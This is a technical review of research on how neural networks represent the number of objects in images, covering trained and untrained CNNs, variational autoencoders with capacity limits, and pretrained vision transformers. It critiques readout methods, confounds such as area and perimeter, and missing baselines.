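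On conflict pairs, where the picture with the higher proportion had fewer white dots, the readout was right 60.6% of the time with the trained AlexNet and 49.9% with the untrained one. When the picture with the higher proportion also had more white dots, the scores were 78.9% and 76.9%, respectively.

A score of 49.9% could come from guessing, but it could also come from a readout that mixes proportion with the number of white dots, since a readout that always chose the picture with more white dots would get every conflict pair wrong. The number of white dots gave the right answer in four out of five test pairs. If the pairs used for fitting had a similar mix, a readout could have got most of them right by relying on that number.

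A high score on conflict pairs can also be misleading. If one picture has a higher proportion of white dots than the other but fewer white dots, it must also have fewer black dots and fewer dots in total. A readout that always chose the picture with fewer dots would get every conflict pair right without using proportion.

This may explain a result that Cho and colleagues leave unexplained. An AlexNet trained on images of random noise scored 72.5% on conflict pairs, well above the network trained on photographs. But it scored only 52.3% on the other pairs, and its readouts of count and proportion were no better than a constant guess. A readout slightly biased toward pictures with fewer black dots would produce this pattern. Conflict scores are therefore meaningful only alongside the scores on the other pairs, and training on photographs raised both.

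These tests concern judgments of proportion. Cho and colleagues also had readouts compare total counts in pairs of pictures that differed by a single dot:

| | Picture with more dots has the higher proportion of white | Picture with more dots has the lower proportion of white |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained AlexNet | 57.4% | 58.4% |
| AlexNet trained on photographs | 71.3% | 68.1% |

Training improved count comparisons most when the difference in count was small. On those pairs, it raised accuracy by about 14 percentage points when proportion did not conflict with count and by about 10 when it did. In the ordinary comparison test, where many pairs are easy, the gain was only 2.6 percentage points.

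The improvement does not depend on total area alone. When Cho and colleagues applied a fixed readout to new pictures, the trained networks remained more accurate whether total area rose with count, stayed the same on average or fell. Total perimeter is still a possible cue, because their three kinds of picture controlled dot size, total area or the extent of the array.

### Angle and overlap

Cho and colleagues attribute the gains to the way training arranges count and proportion within a layer. To find the count direction, they averaged the activity for each of the 30 counts over all proportions, then found the direction in which these averages varied most. They did the same for seven levels of proportion, where two directions were needed to capture most of the variation. In AlexNet, the angle θ between the count direction and the plane of the two proportion directions is given by

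cos θ = |Vᵀu|,

where u is a vector of length 1 along the count direction and the columns of V are two perpendicular vectors of length 1 in the proportion plane. At 0°, the count direction lies inside the proportion plane, and a change in proportion can look to a readout like a change in count. At 90°, the two are independent.

The angle between the count direction and the proportion plane was 5.8° in the untrained AlexNets and 31.6° in the trained ones. If activity moves one unit along the count direction, only 0.10 of a unit lies outside the plane in the untrained networks, compared with 0.52 in the trained ones. Training therefore separates count from proportion considerably but leaves them far from independent.

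The second measure, overlap, describes how easily the activity for one combination of black and white dots could be mistaken for the activity for another. Pictures with the same combination produce a cloud of slightly different activations. For two clouds in one dimension with the same spread σ and centres a distance d apart, the overlap is

e^(−d²/(8σ²)).

Identical clouds have an overlap of 1. The overlap drops to 0.61 when their centres are two spreads apart and to 0.14 when they are four apart. Cho and colleagues calculated the multidimensional version of this overlap for every pair of 495 combinations and averaged the results. Training on photographs reduced the average from 0.282 to 0.083.

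The angle increased and the overlap decreased with training in all 12 architectures tested, including several vision transformers, but the size of the change varied widely. In UniCL Swin-T, which was trained on images with text, the angle rose only from 18.1° to 18.8°. For every architecture except AlexNet and ResNet-50, the comparison used only one trained and one untrained network.

To test whether these properties matter, the researchers edited the activations of trained networks without changing the pictures or the weights. Changing the angle by up to 15° in either direction altered how much the readouts of count and proportion depended on each other but hardly affected their accuracy. The other edit moved each activation towards or away from the average for its combination of dots. More overlap made the readouts less accurate and more dependent on the other quantity's directions.

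The overlap edit was almost certain to affect accuracy, because the researchers used the correct answer for each test picture to choose which average to pull its activation towards, and this makes that answer easier to read. The angle edit is more informative because it separates two properties that accuracy alone can't distinguish. Both edits change only what a readout receives, so neither can show whether the network itself relies on count.

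Without any edits, training made count less dependent on proportion, but not the reverse. Removing the proportion directions raised the mean error for count by 3.22 in the untrained AlexNets and by 1.97 in the trained ones. Removing the count direction raised the error for proportion by 0.26 of a step in the untrained networks and by 0.34 in the trained ones.

### Which kinds of training help?

This separation required neither category labels nor photographs. Cho and colleagues trained AlexNets in eight other ways. One used SimCLR, a contrastive method, and another used RotNet, which learns to tell how far an image has been rotated. A third, "infant vision", used photographs that were blurred and low in contrast at first and gradually became clearer. A fourth used shuffled labels, where each photograph keeps a randomly reassigned category, so the network can only memorise the answers. The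 other four networks learned with SimCLR from artificial images: noise, striped gratings, images with some of the statistics of photographs, and patterns made by small graphics programs called shaders.

The last column gives accuracy on pairs where the pictures differ by one dot and the picture with more dots has the lower proportion of white.

| Training | Angle | Overlap | Mean error for count | One-dot comparisons |
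|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8° | 0.282 | 1.85 | 58.4% |
| Photographs with labels | 31.6° | 0.083 | 1.27 | 68.1% |
| Photographs with labels, infant vision | 51.9° | 0.084 | 1.52 | 63.1% |
| Photographs with shuffled labels | 1.8° | 0.565 | 9.20 | 56.8% |
| Photographs, SimCLR | 46.8° | 0.065 | 1.81 | 68.4% |
| Photographs, RotNet | 32.6° | 0.102 | 1.54 | 61.8% |
| Noise | 1.6° | 0.561 | 8.45 | 58.2% |
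| Gratings | 35.5° | 0.211 | 2.40 | 59.4% |
| Statistical images | 39.9° | 0.062 | 1.84 | 64.4% |
| Shader patterns | 58.3° | 0.052 | 1.95 | 72.4% |

Cho and colleagues emphasise the first two measures, on which richer images generally led to more separation. Shader patterns gave the best values, even though they contain no natural scenes.

SimCLR training on photographs lowered the mean error only from 1.85, the untrained network's error, to 1.81, and SimCLR training on shader patterns raised it to 1.95. Yet these two kinds of training gave the highest scores on one-dot comparisons. A researcher who looked only at the mean error would miss this clear improvement and conclude that contrastive training does nothing for count. The same could easily happen with reconstruction-trained models, so a single score against an untrained network is not enough to establish what training contributed.

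Training can also destroy a readable count. With shuffled labels, the mean error rose to 9.20, worse than always giving the median answer, even though the network had seen the same photographs as the successful classifier. What a network has to learn from the images therefore matters as much as the images themselves, and a trained network may do worse than its untrained copy. When Cho and colleagues shuffled only some of the labels, the angle and overlap were between their values for correct and fully shuffled labels.

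### Training to count and the bias towards area

*Counting Training Creates Number-Biased Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, a preprint, measures the effect of training another way, by comparing how easily number and total area can be decoded from ResNeXt-50, a convolutional network. Area was easier to decode than number both before training and after the network had learned to classify photographs. Models trained without labels on naturalistic visual input showed no bias toward either quantity.

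Training the network to report the number of dots reversed the bias after a single pass through the training pictures. Number then accounted for 95% of the variation along the main axis of the network's activity, and area for none. The preprint suggests that learning to count could similarly explain why young children give more weight to area and adults to number.

The preprint's result and that of Cho and colleagues can both be true. Cho and colleagues found that training on photographs made count much easier to read from the same architecture. In their ResNeXt-50, the mean error fell from 10.21, worse than a constant guess, to 1.66. The preprint's bias is a comparison between count and area. If training makes both easier to read, area can remain easier to read than count even as the readout of count improves greatly. The size of the difference also depends on the test pictures, since a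 quantity that varies more widely is usually easier to decode.

The rapid reversal shows that count labels can move a network towards number, but not that they are necessary. Testolin and colleagues trained deep belief networks without labels, and the networks' readout also shifted during training, from following total perimeter most closely to following count. However, the training images contained only dots, so count was one of the few ways the images differed. Photographs differ in many more ways, so a network trained on them could learn many things besides count.

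## How well do modern autoencoders encode count, and how does compression affect it?

D'Amato and colleagues trained 14 versions of the same variational autoencoder on pictures of scattered squares, changing only how much information the latent code could carry. Count was easiest to read from the version with the loosest limit and hardest from the one with the tightest. This fits poorly with the idea that a network learns abstract properties such as number because it has no room for the details.

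Each network has five convolutional layers in its encoder and five in its decoder, with a code of 256 numbers between them. The squares in the 50,000 training pictures never overlap. Squares in the same picture vary in size, and their sides range from about 10 to 100 pixels across the set, but their total area is nearly the same in every picture. These sizes are consistent with a total area of about 10,000 pixels, which is the area of one square with a side of 100 or fifty with sides of about 14.

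If the total area is always about 10,000 pixels, the average square in an image of N squares covers 10,000/N pixels, so the average size reveals the count. D'Amato and colleagues argue that the varied sizes stop the network from using object size as a cue, but the variation only rules out the size of any single square.

### A loss with a capacity target

Training minimises the following quantity, averaged over the images x and the codes z drawn for them:

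−log p(x | z) + β × |KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)) − C|.

The first term is the reconstruction error, where p(x | z) is the probability that the decoder assigns to the original image given only the code. If the decoder treats each pixel as either black or white, a black pixel that it rates 90% likely to be black adds 0.1 nats to the error, and one that it rates 10% likely adds 2.3.

The second term limits the code. For every image, the encoder produces a mean μ and a spread σ for each of the 256 numbers, and together these define the cloud q(z | x). The prior p(z) is a fixed reference cloud, typically with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 for every number. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the image's cloud departs from the reference. For one number in the code it is

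½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²).

A number with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every image carries no information about the image and adds no penalty. One with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8 nats.

C is the capacity, fixed throughout training, and β sets how strictly training enforces it. The vertical bars mean the loss penalises a divergence below C as well as one above it. Without them, a powerful decoder can learn to ignore the code, in which case the divergence falls to zero.

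The divergence is only an upper limit on what the code conveys about the image. Averaged over all images, it equals

I(image; code) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes across the whole picture set. The second part grows when the codes spread out more widely than the reference cloud, even if they convey nothing more.

### How much information do fifty squares contain?

To find out which capacities are tight, D'Amato and colleagues estimated how many nats are needed to describe a picture perfectly. They described each square by the position of its top-left corner and its side length. From 10,000 simulated pictures of 50 squares, they estimated that one square takes 13.18 nats, equivalent to a choice among about 530,000 equally likely squares.

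Listing 50 squares in order would take 50 × 13.18 = 659 nats. But the order doesn't matter, and 50 squares can be listed in 50! ways, so the description can be shorter by ln(50!), or about 148 nats, which leaves 511 nats.

The estimate ignores the rule against overlaps, which makes some arrangements impossible and so lowers the true figure slightly. The value of 13.18 is also slightly above ln(500,000), or 13.12, the maximum that a simple frequency table of 500,000 squares can yield.

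By the same formula, an ideal code could describe four squares exactly with 50 nats, eight with 100 nats, and 27 with 300 nats. A 50-nat network therefore has to blur most of its pictures.

At the high end, a picture of 50 squares contains only about 500 nats of information, a tenth of the 5,000-nat target. The code cannot contain more information about the picture than the picture itself does, so if training meets its target, at least nine tenths of the divergence must come from the spread of the codes. D'Amato and colleagues chose such a high limit because networks with continuous codes use capacity inefficiently, and they describe the result as nearly lossless. The 5,000-nat limit is best understood as a setting at which capacity no longer restricts what the network can encode.

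### What changed with capacity

The 14 capacities were 50 nats, every multiple of 100 from 100 to 1,000 nats, and 1,500, 2,500 and 5,000 nats. The mean error and the Weber fraction fell as capacity rose, roughly following a power law. Based on the lowest and highest capacities, each doubling of capacity reduced the mean error by about 15%.

At both extremes, the researchers also trained a version with count labels. They attached a linear readout to the code and added its squared error to the loss, so training shaped the code and the readout together. The table gives results for all four networks, including mean errors on the two new sets of pictures, for which the researchers refitted the readouts.

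| Network | Mean error | Weber fraction | Mean error, new object sizes | Mean error, new field sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 nats | 1.71 | 0.11 | 1.76–2.65 | 1.78–2.30 |
| 5,000 nats, with count labels | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.87–1.81 | 1.22–1.59 |
| 50 nats | 5.08 | 0.39 | 5.67–11.07 | 3.67–4.54 |
| 50 nats, with count labels | 3.70 | 0.25 | 3.74–7.06 | 3.38–4.41 |

Training with labels halved the error at a capacity of 5,000 nats but reduced it by only about a quarter at 50 nats. D'Amato and colleagues conclude that the poor performance at 50 nats is mainly due to limited capacity rather than the training goal.

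This is true only in a loose sense, because 50 nats are more than enough to encode an exact count. If errors are bell-shaped, an estimate of count needs about ln(14.4/e) nats, where 14.4 is the standard deviation of the counts and e is the root-mean-square error. By this formula, the readout extracts about 0.8 nats about count from the 50-nat network and about 1.9 from the 5,000-nat network. The loss favored using the 50-nat network's capacity to reconstruct pixels instead. Even with labels, the loss included the reconstruction error summed over 65,536 pixels, which can easily outweigh the penalty for a wrong count.

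Capacity also changed how much the networks relied on cues other than number. The researchers used the image pairs and human data from Testolin and colleagues, whose dot arrays vary independently in count, Size and Spacing. For each of the 14 networks, they fitted a new readout to 15,200 pairs and measured how much weight each property had in the readout's choices. As capacity increased, count gained weight and Size lost it, while the weight of Spacing stayed about the same.

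The moderately compressed networks, with capacities of 300 to 1,000 nats, resembled people most closely, even though a less compressed network was more accurate. On these dot pictures, raising the capacity from 1,000 to 5,000 nats lowered the Weber fraction only from 0.14 to 0.12.

The paper also reports that errors grow in proportion to count, as they do in people, even without a tight limit on capacity. Figures in D'Amato's doctoral thesis, *Efficient Neural Coding Under Resource Constraints* (2025), which covers an earlier version of the experiment, only partly support this. At 5,000 nats, the estimates had an average standard deviation of 1.3 for pictures with fewer than five squares and 2.8 for pictures with more than 46. The spread roughly doubled while the count rose about twentyfold.

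The thesis compares the 50-nat network to children with dyscalculia, a learning disability that affects the understanding of numbers. The network's Weber fraction of 0.38 is similar to that of ten-year-olds with the condition. But anything that adds noise to the estimates would raise the Weber fraction, so the similarity is weak evidence about what causes dyscalculia.

### Does the same formula work on new pictures?

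D'Amato and colleagues describe the code at 5,000 nats as robust and largely separate from object size and spacing. But for new kinds of pictures, they report results only for readouts refitted to each set, which can rely on a different cue each time.

D'Amato's thesis also reports results with the original readouts kept fixed. The table below shows the square roots of the thesis's squared errors, so that they are on the same scale as the count. Always guessing the average count would give an error of 14.4. The last two columns show the switching point of the fixed classifier that classifies pictures by whether they have more than 25 squares. The switching point is the number of squares at which the classifier is equally likely to output "more" or "fewer". Switching points above 50 are extrapolations.

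| Pictures | Error, fixed readout (5,000 nats) | Error, refitted readout (5,000 nats) | Switching point (5,000 nats) | Switching point (50 nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 2.2 | 2.2 | 25 (assumed) | 25 (assumed) |
| Squares with a side of 4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 29.9 | 111.8 |
| Side of 8 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 24.6 | 37.6 |
| Side of 12 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 24.8 | 27.0 |
| Side of 16 | 3.9 | 1.5 | 26.1 | 22.4 |
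| Side of 20 | 6.9 | 1.2 | 27.7 | 19.5 |
| Squares within a radius of 65 | 12.2 | 1.1 | 51.9 | 4,382 |
| Radius of 85 | 8.3 | 1.7 | 36.4 | 149.8 |
| Radius of 105 | 4.6 | 2.0 | 28.0 | 73.5 |
| Radius of 125 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 25.4 | 49.7 |
| Radius of 150 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 24.6 | 42.7 |

At 5,000 nats, the fixed classifier's switching point stays between 24.6 and 29.9 as object size changes, even though the largest squares have 25 times the area of the smallest. This is better evidence for a count code than the refitted readouts provide, because it conflicts with the simplest alternative explanations.

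The network could instead have relied on total perimeter, which still increases with count when total area is nearly constant. If total area is exactly 10,000 pixels and the sizes vary to the same degree in every picture, a linear readout of total perimeter alone would have a mean error of about 2.4 on the training pictures, not far above the network's 1.71. But the classifier's results on the new sizes don't fit this explanation. Twenty-five equal squares with a total area of 10,000 pixels have a total perimeter of 2,000 pixels. Squares with a side of 4 pixels reach that perimeter at 125 squares, so a classifier that followed perimeter would switch at about 125, but this one switched at about 30.

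Average object size fails too, because a classifier that followed it would treat any picture of tiny squares as having a very high count. Even the area-corrected perimeter does not fit perfectly, because it underestimates the number of squares when their sizes vary, as they do in the training pictures. A readout calibrated to make up for this should overestimate the count in pictures of equal squares and switch below 25. If the sides typically varied by half their mean, it would switch at 20. The paper does not say how much they varied, so the argument against this measure is weaker.

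The fixed readout is hardly better than a constant guess, however, when the squares are crowded within 65 pixels of the centre, about a fifth of the picture's area. The classifier would switch only at 52 squares, more than any picture contains. It can still rank crowded pictures by count, with a Weber fraction of 0.15, but it greatly underestimates the counts. People also underestimate the number of objects in tightly packed displays, though the network's error here is about twofold.

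The thesis attributes the decline to the readouts rather than the code, because refitting brings the error down to 1.1. Results from the 50-nat network show why this is weak evidence. The researchers appear to have refitted a separate readout for each object size. For squares with a side of 20, this gave the 50-nat network an error of 2.8, far lower than its 6.4 on the kind of pictures it was trained on. The network can hardly represent number better in unfamiliar pictures than in familiar ones, but a readout refitted to squares of a single size can use total area instead.

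The paper's results fit this explanation. At 50 nats, the refitted readouts were more accurate on all five field sizes than on the original pictures, but less accurate on all five object sizes. Total area is a reliable cue to count in the field-size set, provided that its squares are all the same size, but not in the object-size set.

At 5,000 nats, the code therefore represents count fairly independently of object size but not of spacing. Training with count labels did not fix this, as the label-trained network's classifier also switched too late for the most crowded pictures, at about 40 squares. Both networks were trained on pictures in which the squares could land anywhere, so few contained a tight cluster. The readouts for dots were all refitted, so it is unknown whether the same formula works for squares and dots.

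### Does compression force abstraction?

D'Amato's thesis presents number sense as an ability that can arise from the efficient coding of images under limited resources. In its results, however, the tighter the limit, the less accurately a readout could recover the count and the more its answers depended on object size. This is the opposite of what we would expect if a network that cannot store every square kept a summary instead, such as how many there are.

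The switching points show most clearly that the compressed network's readout behaves much more like a measure of perimeter than the 5,000-nat network's does. At 50 nats, the classifier's switching point falls from 112 to 20 as the squares grow from 4 to 20 pixels. If the classifier followed total perimeter, the switching point would fall from 125 to 25.

What compression preserves depends on which errors the loss penalizes. *The geometry of efficient codes* (D'Amato, Lancia and Pezzulo, 2024) studied this with pictures of corridors that varied in only two ways. When capacity was low, the networks merged similar pictures into shared prototypes. For a network trained to reproduce pixels, pictures are similar when they have many pixels in common, which has little to do with how many objects they show.

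In an image of 30 squares with a total area of 10,000 pixels, removing one average square changes about 333 pixels, while moving all 30 to new random places changes about 17,000. Measured by changed pixels, the original is about 50 times closer to the image with 29 squares than to the rearranged image with 30. A network that has to give some images the same code will therefore have a much lower pixel error if it merges the original with the 29-square image, which loses the difference in count. For compression to favour number, the loss would have to penalise errors in number more heavily than errors in position.

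All 14 networks compressed each picture into 256 numbers, so the experiment does not show what would happen without that bottleneck. The researchers also appear to have trained only one network at each capacity, although the trend across 14 capacities is unlikely to be due to chance.

It is also somewhat surprising that the loosest limit gave the most readable count, because a code can preserve everything without making the count easy to read. For example, a picture might have three places, a, b and c, each either holding a square (1) or empty (0). One code lists a, b and c, and their sum is the count. Another lists a, whether a and b differ, and whether b and c differ. A decoder can redraw the picture perfectly from either code. But if all eight pictures are equally likely, the best linear readout of the second code is 1 + a, which is off by 0.5 squares on average, compared with 0.75 for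 a constant guess.

Large capacity therefore makes a readable count possible but does not guarantee it. Lower noise probably explains part of the improvement. A tight capacity limit forces the encoder to map images to broad, overlapping distributions, so a count read from a sampled code is noisy too. Lower noise cannot explain why the 5,000-nat code arranges count almost linearly.

That code is also not quite lossless in practice. In the thesis, the fixed readout's root-mean-square error rose from 2.2 on the original pictures to 3.1 on the network's reconstructions.

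### A number line and pictures made to order

D'Amato and colleagues also looked for count in the code without fitting a readout. They calculated the principal components of the 256-number codes, which are the directions in which the codes vary most. The pictures lie roughly in order of count, from 1 to 50, along the first component, and the researchers call this ordering a number line.

This result is striking because the network never received a count, yet the direction along which its code varies most tracks count or something closely related to it. But in the training pictures, total perimeter rises and average object size falls as count increases, so a line ordered by either of them would look the same as one ordered by count.

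The number line also depends on the pictures. When the researchers used squares of five fixed sizes, the codes formed five separate bands, one for each size, and count varied along each band. For the dot arrays, they show count along the second and third components instead of the first, so count is still visible in the code but is probably no longer its main source of variation.

A number line is also weak evidence of precision. The 50-nat network has one too, although its mean error is three times as large. Its line is about a tenth as long, but this is largely an effect of the loss. The divergence includes the squares of the means, so a low target pulls all the codes towards zero.

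Count is spread over many of the 256 numbers. The researchers fitted readouts to more and more of them, starting with those that correlated best with count. The first 20 improved the readouts most, and the others added smaller improvements. In the 50-nat network, only about 70 contributed at all. Most of the numbers rise or fall steadily across the whole range of counts, like the summation units in earlier networks.

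The researchers then tried to generate pictures with a chosen count. For each count from 1 to 50, they proceeded as follows:

1. They collected the codes of all training pictures with that count, about 1,000 on average.
2. They described these codes as a mixture of 28 bell-shaped clouds.
3. They drew 100 new codes from the mixture and decoded them into pictures.
4. They turned the pictures into pure black and white and counted the connected patches of black.

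The counting method may partly explain the shortfall at large counts, because it counts two touching squares as one. If fifty squares with 14-pixel sides were placed at random, with overlap allowed, about 15 pairs would overlap.

The high accuracy reported for small counts may also be slightly overstated. The researchers chose whichever number of clouds and black-and-white threshold made the generated counts best match the targets. With 28 clouds for about 1,000 pictures, each cloud describes only about 36 pictures, so the new codes may stay close to the codes of those pictures.

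D'Amato and colleagues interpret the test as showing that count can be controlled independently, but the procedure does not isolate count. The total area of the squares is the same in pictures of 10 and pictures of 40, so the squares in pictures of 40 are smaller. Moving from one set of codes to the other therefore changes the size of the squares as well as their number. A test of independent control would have to add squares without changing the existing ones.

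### The missing baselines

The supplement adds results for the label-trained networks, the tests on reconstructed pictures and further analyses of individual units. Neither the supplement nor the thesis includes a readout of raw pixels, their principal components or simple measurements such as perimeter, and neither includes an untrained encoder.

Comparing capacities is a partial substitute for testing an untrained encoder. Because the 14 networks share an architecture and a set of training pictures, the comparison shows that the capacity limit used in training affects how readable the count is, but not that training made the count more readable than it was at the start. If an encoder with random weights already does well, the 14 results may mainly show how much of that readability each level of compression destroys. This is plausible, because Cho and colleagues found that untrained networks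 did about as well as pretrained ones on basic number comparisons.

A recent study of deep belief networks has a similar gap, because it included no untrained networks. In the bachelor's thesis *Numerosity Perception in Deep Belief Networks*, Milovanović (2025) trained 120 networks on 87,880 pictures of 1 to 40 dots that varied independently in count, Size and Spacing. Half of the networks learned one layer at a time, like the 2012 network. The other half updated both layers together, which is closer to how the brain develops, and Milovanović used these for the number tasks. The thesis describes linear readouts from these networks as accurate at comparing two pictures, comparing one picture with a fixed number and estimating a count. The design covered 12 architectures, several ways of fitting the readout and training sets as small as 1% of the original 15,200 pairs.

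The missing test for the autoencoder would be easy to run. D'Amato's team has released its code, pictures and trained networks, so other researchers could fit the same readout to the same encoder with random weights.

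## Does the result hold for photographs and for large pretrained models?

Objects in photographs are harder to tell apart than black squares on a white background, because they overlap, differ in shape and colour, and stand in front of other things. Most experiments with photographs have tested networks trained with labels, and only a few have tested models trained to reconstruct images.

### An autoencoder trained on photographs

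An early attempt was *Subitizing with Variational Autoencoders* (Wever and Runia, 2018). Subitizing means seeing at a glance how many objects there are, which people can do for up to about four. Wever and Runia used some 14,000 photographs, each labeled as showing 0, 1, 2, 3, or 4 or more prominent objects. Many show a single central object or none, so the researchers first trained their autoencoder on 80,000 artificial images, made by pasting cut-out objects onto photographed scenes. They then gradually added the real photographs. The autoencoder's latent code had 180 numbers.

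A loss based only on pixels gave blurry reconstructions, and the network had trouble reproducing several objects at once. To fix this, Wever and Runia also passed each original and its reconstruction through VGG-19, an image classifier, and penalised differences between the activations in three of its early layers. VGG-19 had learned from category labels, so labels indirectly influenced the code, although Wever and Runia describe the autoencoder as unsupervised.

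After training, they froze the autoencoder and used the count labels to train a nonlinear classifier, with two layers of 160 units, on its codes. The table gives the classifier's average precision for each label, in per cent. This measures how close to the top the photographs of, say, two objects come when all test photographs are ranked by the classifier's confidence that they show two objects. GIST and SIFT are hand-designed image descriptions, GIST of the whole image and SIFT of small regions.

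| Prominent objects | Autoencoder | Chance | GIST | SIFT | Network trained with count labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0 | 27.5 | 67.4 | 83.0 | 93.6 |
| 1 | 49.0 | 46.5 | 65.0 | 68.1 | 93.8 |
| 2 | 40.0 | 18.6 | 32.3 | 35.1 | 75.2 |
| 3 | 27.0 | 11.7 | 17.5 | 26.6 | 58.6 |
| 4 or more | 30.0 | 9.7 | 24.7 | 38.1 | 71.6 |
| Mean of the five | 44.4 | 22.8 | 41.4 | 50.1 | 78.6 |

Nearly half of the autoencoder's advantage over chance comes from recognising photographs with no prominent object, which doesn't require counting. It barely beats chance on photographs of one object but does better on two or more, where its average of 32 is well above GIST's 25 and about equal to SIFT's 33. Training on photographs therefore produced a code about as useful for this task as older, hand-designed image descriptions. There is no comparison with an untrained encoder.

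The evidence that the code separates count from object area is even weaker. Wever and Runia made 35,000 artificial images, each with up to four copies of the same object. Like Stoianov and Zorzi, they looked for individual numbers in the code that followed log count or log total area. They found one or two, but only after lowering the 2012 threshold for explained variation from 10% to 5%. Count and area together explained only about 6% of the variation in each.

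They also required a coefficient below 0.1 for the other quantity, but this limit is loose when the main effect is so small. Suppose a unit had a count coefficient of 0.22 and an area coefficient just under 0.1. If count and area varied independently and all variables had the same spread, count and area would together explain about 6% of the variation in the unit's response. The unit would pass as an area-invariant count detector, although its response to area would be nearly half as strong as its response to count.

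### Why researchers turned to pretrained networks

Kajić and Nematzadeh (2023), in *Evaluating Visual Number Discrimination in Deep Neural Networks*, asked whether standard image networks could learn a basic number task from a few hundred labelled pictures. They started from random weights and trained each network to label pictures of one or two circles "few" and pictures of six or seven "many". They then tested it on new pictures, including some with three, four or five circles. They used six types of picture, with different controls on size, total area and total outline length, and 400 training pictures of each type.

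Error rates differed greatly between architectures. Swin, a transformer that combines neighbouring image patches in stages, misclassified less than 1% of the familiar numbers on five of the six types. ViT, the plainer transformer that most large pretrained models use, had error rates between 2% and 38%, often no better than those of a small generic network.

Even the good networks often failed when the researchers changed the type of picture. After training on circles with a constant total outline, some networks gave exactly reversed answers on other types, labelling small numbers "many" and large ones "few". If total outline is constant, seven circles cover only a seventh of the area that one circle covers, so a network can learn that a larger white area means "few". This rule gives the wrong answer wherever area rises with number. Training on five types at once helped, but the networks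 still did poorly on thin outlines of constant total length.

In Swin, the activations for pictures with the same number of circles often clustered together, and the clusters were ordered by number, even when the network's answers were wrong. The fixed output layer was failing to convert these activations into correct answers. Kajić and Nematzadeh suggested that pretraining on larger and more varied image sets might make the skill transfer better.

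Some earlier evidence suggests that training on photographs affects how networks represent number in real scenes. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* compares a pretrained AlexNet with an untrained one and finds a code for number, spread over groups of units, that it attributes to training. It suggests that this code may arise because the network learns to separate objects from their background. However, AlexNet is trained to classify images, so this result is not direct evidence about models trained to reconstruct them.

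### Five pretrained networks and their random copies

The most useful experiment for judging reconstruction on a large scale is by Aota, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-trained Models Can Count (Almost)*. They took five pretrained networks, fitted readouts of count to the frozen activations, and did the same with randomly initialised versions. One network was ResNet-50, a convolutional classifier. The other four were vision transformers of similar size, each with 12 successive blocks:

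- **AugReg.** The paper lists it as self-supervised, but the identifier of the downloaded model indicates that it learned from ImageNet's category labels.
- **CLIP** learned to match images with their captions.
- **DINOv2** learned without labels, mainly by giving similar codes to different views of the same image.
- **The masked autoencoder** learned to fill in the missing parts of images. It is the only one of the five trained by reconstruction.

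A vision transformer keeps a separate list of activations for each patch of the image. Aota's team averaged these lists over all patches and passed the result to a readout with a hidden layer of 128 units. Each task had 1,000 labelled pictures for fitting the readout and 300 for testing it.

In the plain task, the pictures showed 0 to 50 white discs of a single size on black. In the selective tasks, the pictures mixed two kinds of object, and the goal was to count only one kind. The two kinds were discs with radii of 20 and 25 pixels, squares and hexagons of equal area, or red and blue discs. A further task placed coloured discs on photographs. Each table cell gives the pretrained network's mean error, then the random network's, using whichever block did best.

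| Task | AugReg | CLIP | DINOv2 | Masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discs with a radius of 5 | 0.95 / 12.01 | 1.47 / 12.07 | 1.51 / 11.90 | 0.80 / 12.14 |
| Discs with a radius of 25 | 0.64 / 0.22 | 1.12 / 0.21 | 0.56 / 0.09 | 0.37 / 0.20 |
| Only the smaller of two disc sizes | 4.22 / 9.82 | 8.69 / 9.77 | 4.80 / 10.78 | 1.50 / 9.67 |
| Only squares, among hexagons | 0.74 / 5.02 | 0.91 / 5.03 | 0.94 / 5.09 | 0.72 / 5.03 |
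| Only red discs, among blue | 1.20 / 0.73 | 2.41 / 1.00 | 6.03 / 1.31 | 0.74 / 0.79 |
| Discs on varying photographs | 2.87 / 12.50 | 3.02 / 12.34 | 3.04 / 12.58 | 2.59 / 12.68 |

The masked autoencoder has the lowest error of the four pretrained transformers in every row. Its lead is large for counting discs of one size among discs of another, and small for shapes and photographic backgrounds. Each column covers a single pretrained network, and the four networks differ in both training images and training goal, so reconstruction may not be the reason for the lead.

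### Why random weights do so well on large discs

For discs with a radius of 25 pixels, every random network beat its pretrained counterpart. This is plausible because the count can be calculated from the number of white pixels alone. Each disc covers about 1,963 pixels, so a picture with 19,630 white pixels contains ten discs, wherever they lie.

Averaging over patches gives this kind of total almost automatically. The first step of a transformer multiplies the pixels of every patch by the same weights, so each disc adds a similar amount to the average even if the weights are random. The readout then only has to rescale the average. Training can only make this measurement worse, for example by making the network less sensitive to brightness.

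The advantage disappears when the discs vary. Cho and colleagues fitted linear readouts to the same transformer architecture, ViT-B/16, using their own, more varied dot pictures, and found a mean error of 5.18 with random weights and 1.40 after training with category labels.

When the discs had a radius of 5, the random networks did little better than a constant guess, which would be off by about 12.7. Total area still determines the count exactly, as it does for large discs, but fifty discs of this size cover only 1.5% of the picture. The average activation therefore changes very little, and the readout may have missed this small change.

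*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) documents a similar problem. Its random networks had 14 to 29 times less variance in their features than pretrained ones, so a fixed penalty on large weights limited their readouts much more. With the fixed penalty, a readout of one random transformer explained 33% of the variation in its target. Tuning the penalty raised this to 66%, but raised the figure for the pretrained version only from 88% to 91%. The gap between 0.80 and 12.14 for small discs shows that pretraining made the count easier to fit, but it therefore probably exaggerates how much.

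### Counting by size, shape and colour

Total area is not enough when discs of two sizes appear together, because 25 discs with a radius of 20 cover exactly as much as 16 discs with a radius of 25. But area and outline length together are enough. Let x be the number of small discs and y the number of large ones, and write a for total area divided by π and p for total perimeter divided by 2π. Then

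a = 400x + 625y and p = 20x + 25y,

which gives

x = (25p − a)/100 and y = (a − 20p)/125.

For example, ten small discs and four large ones give a = 6,500 and p = 300, and the formulas return 10 and 4. A readout can therefore count discs of one size even if the network never treats a disc as an object. The masked autoencoder's error of 1.50 still shows that a readout can get more than total area from it. This was apparently not true of the random networks, whose errors were around 10.

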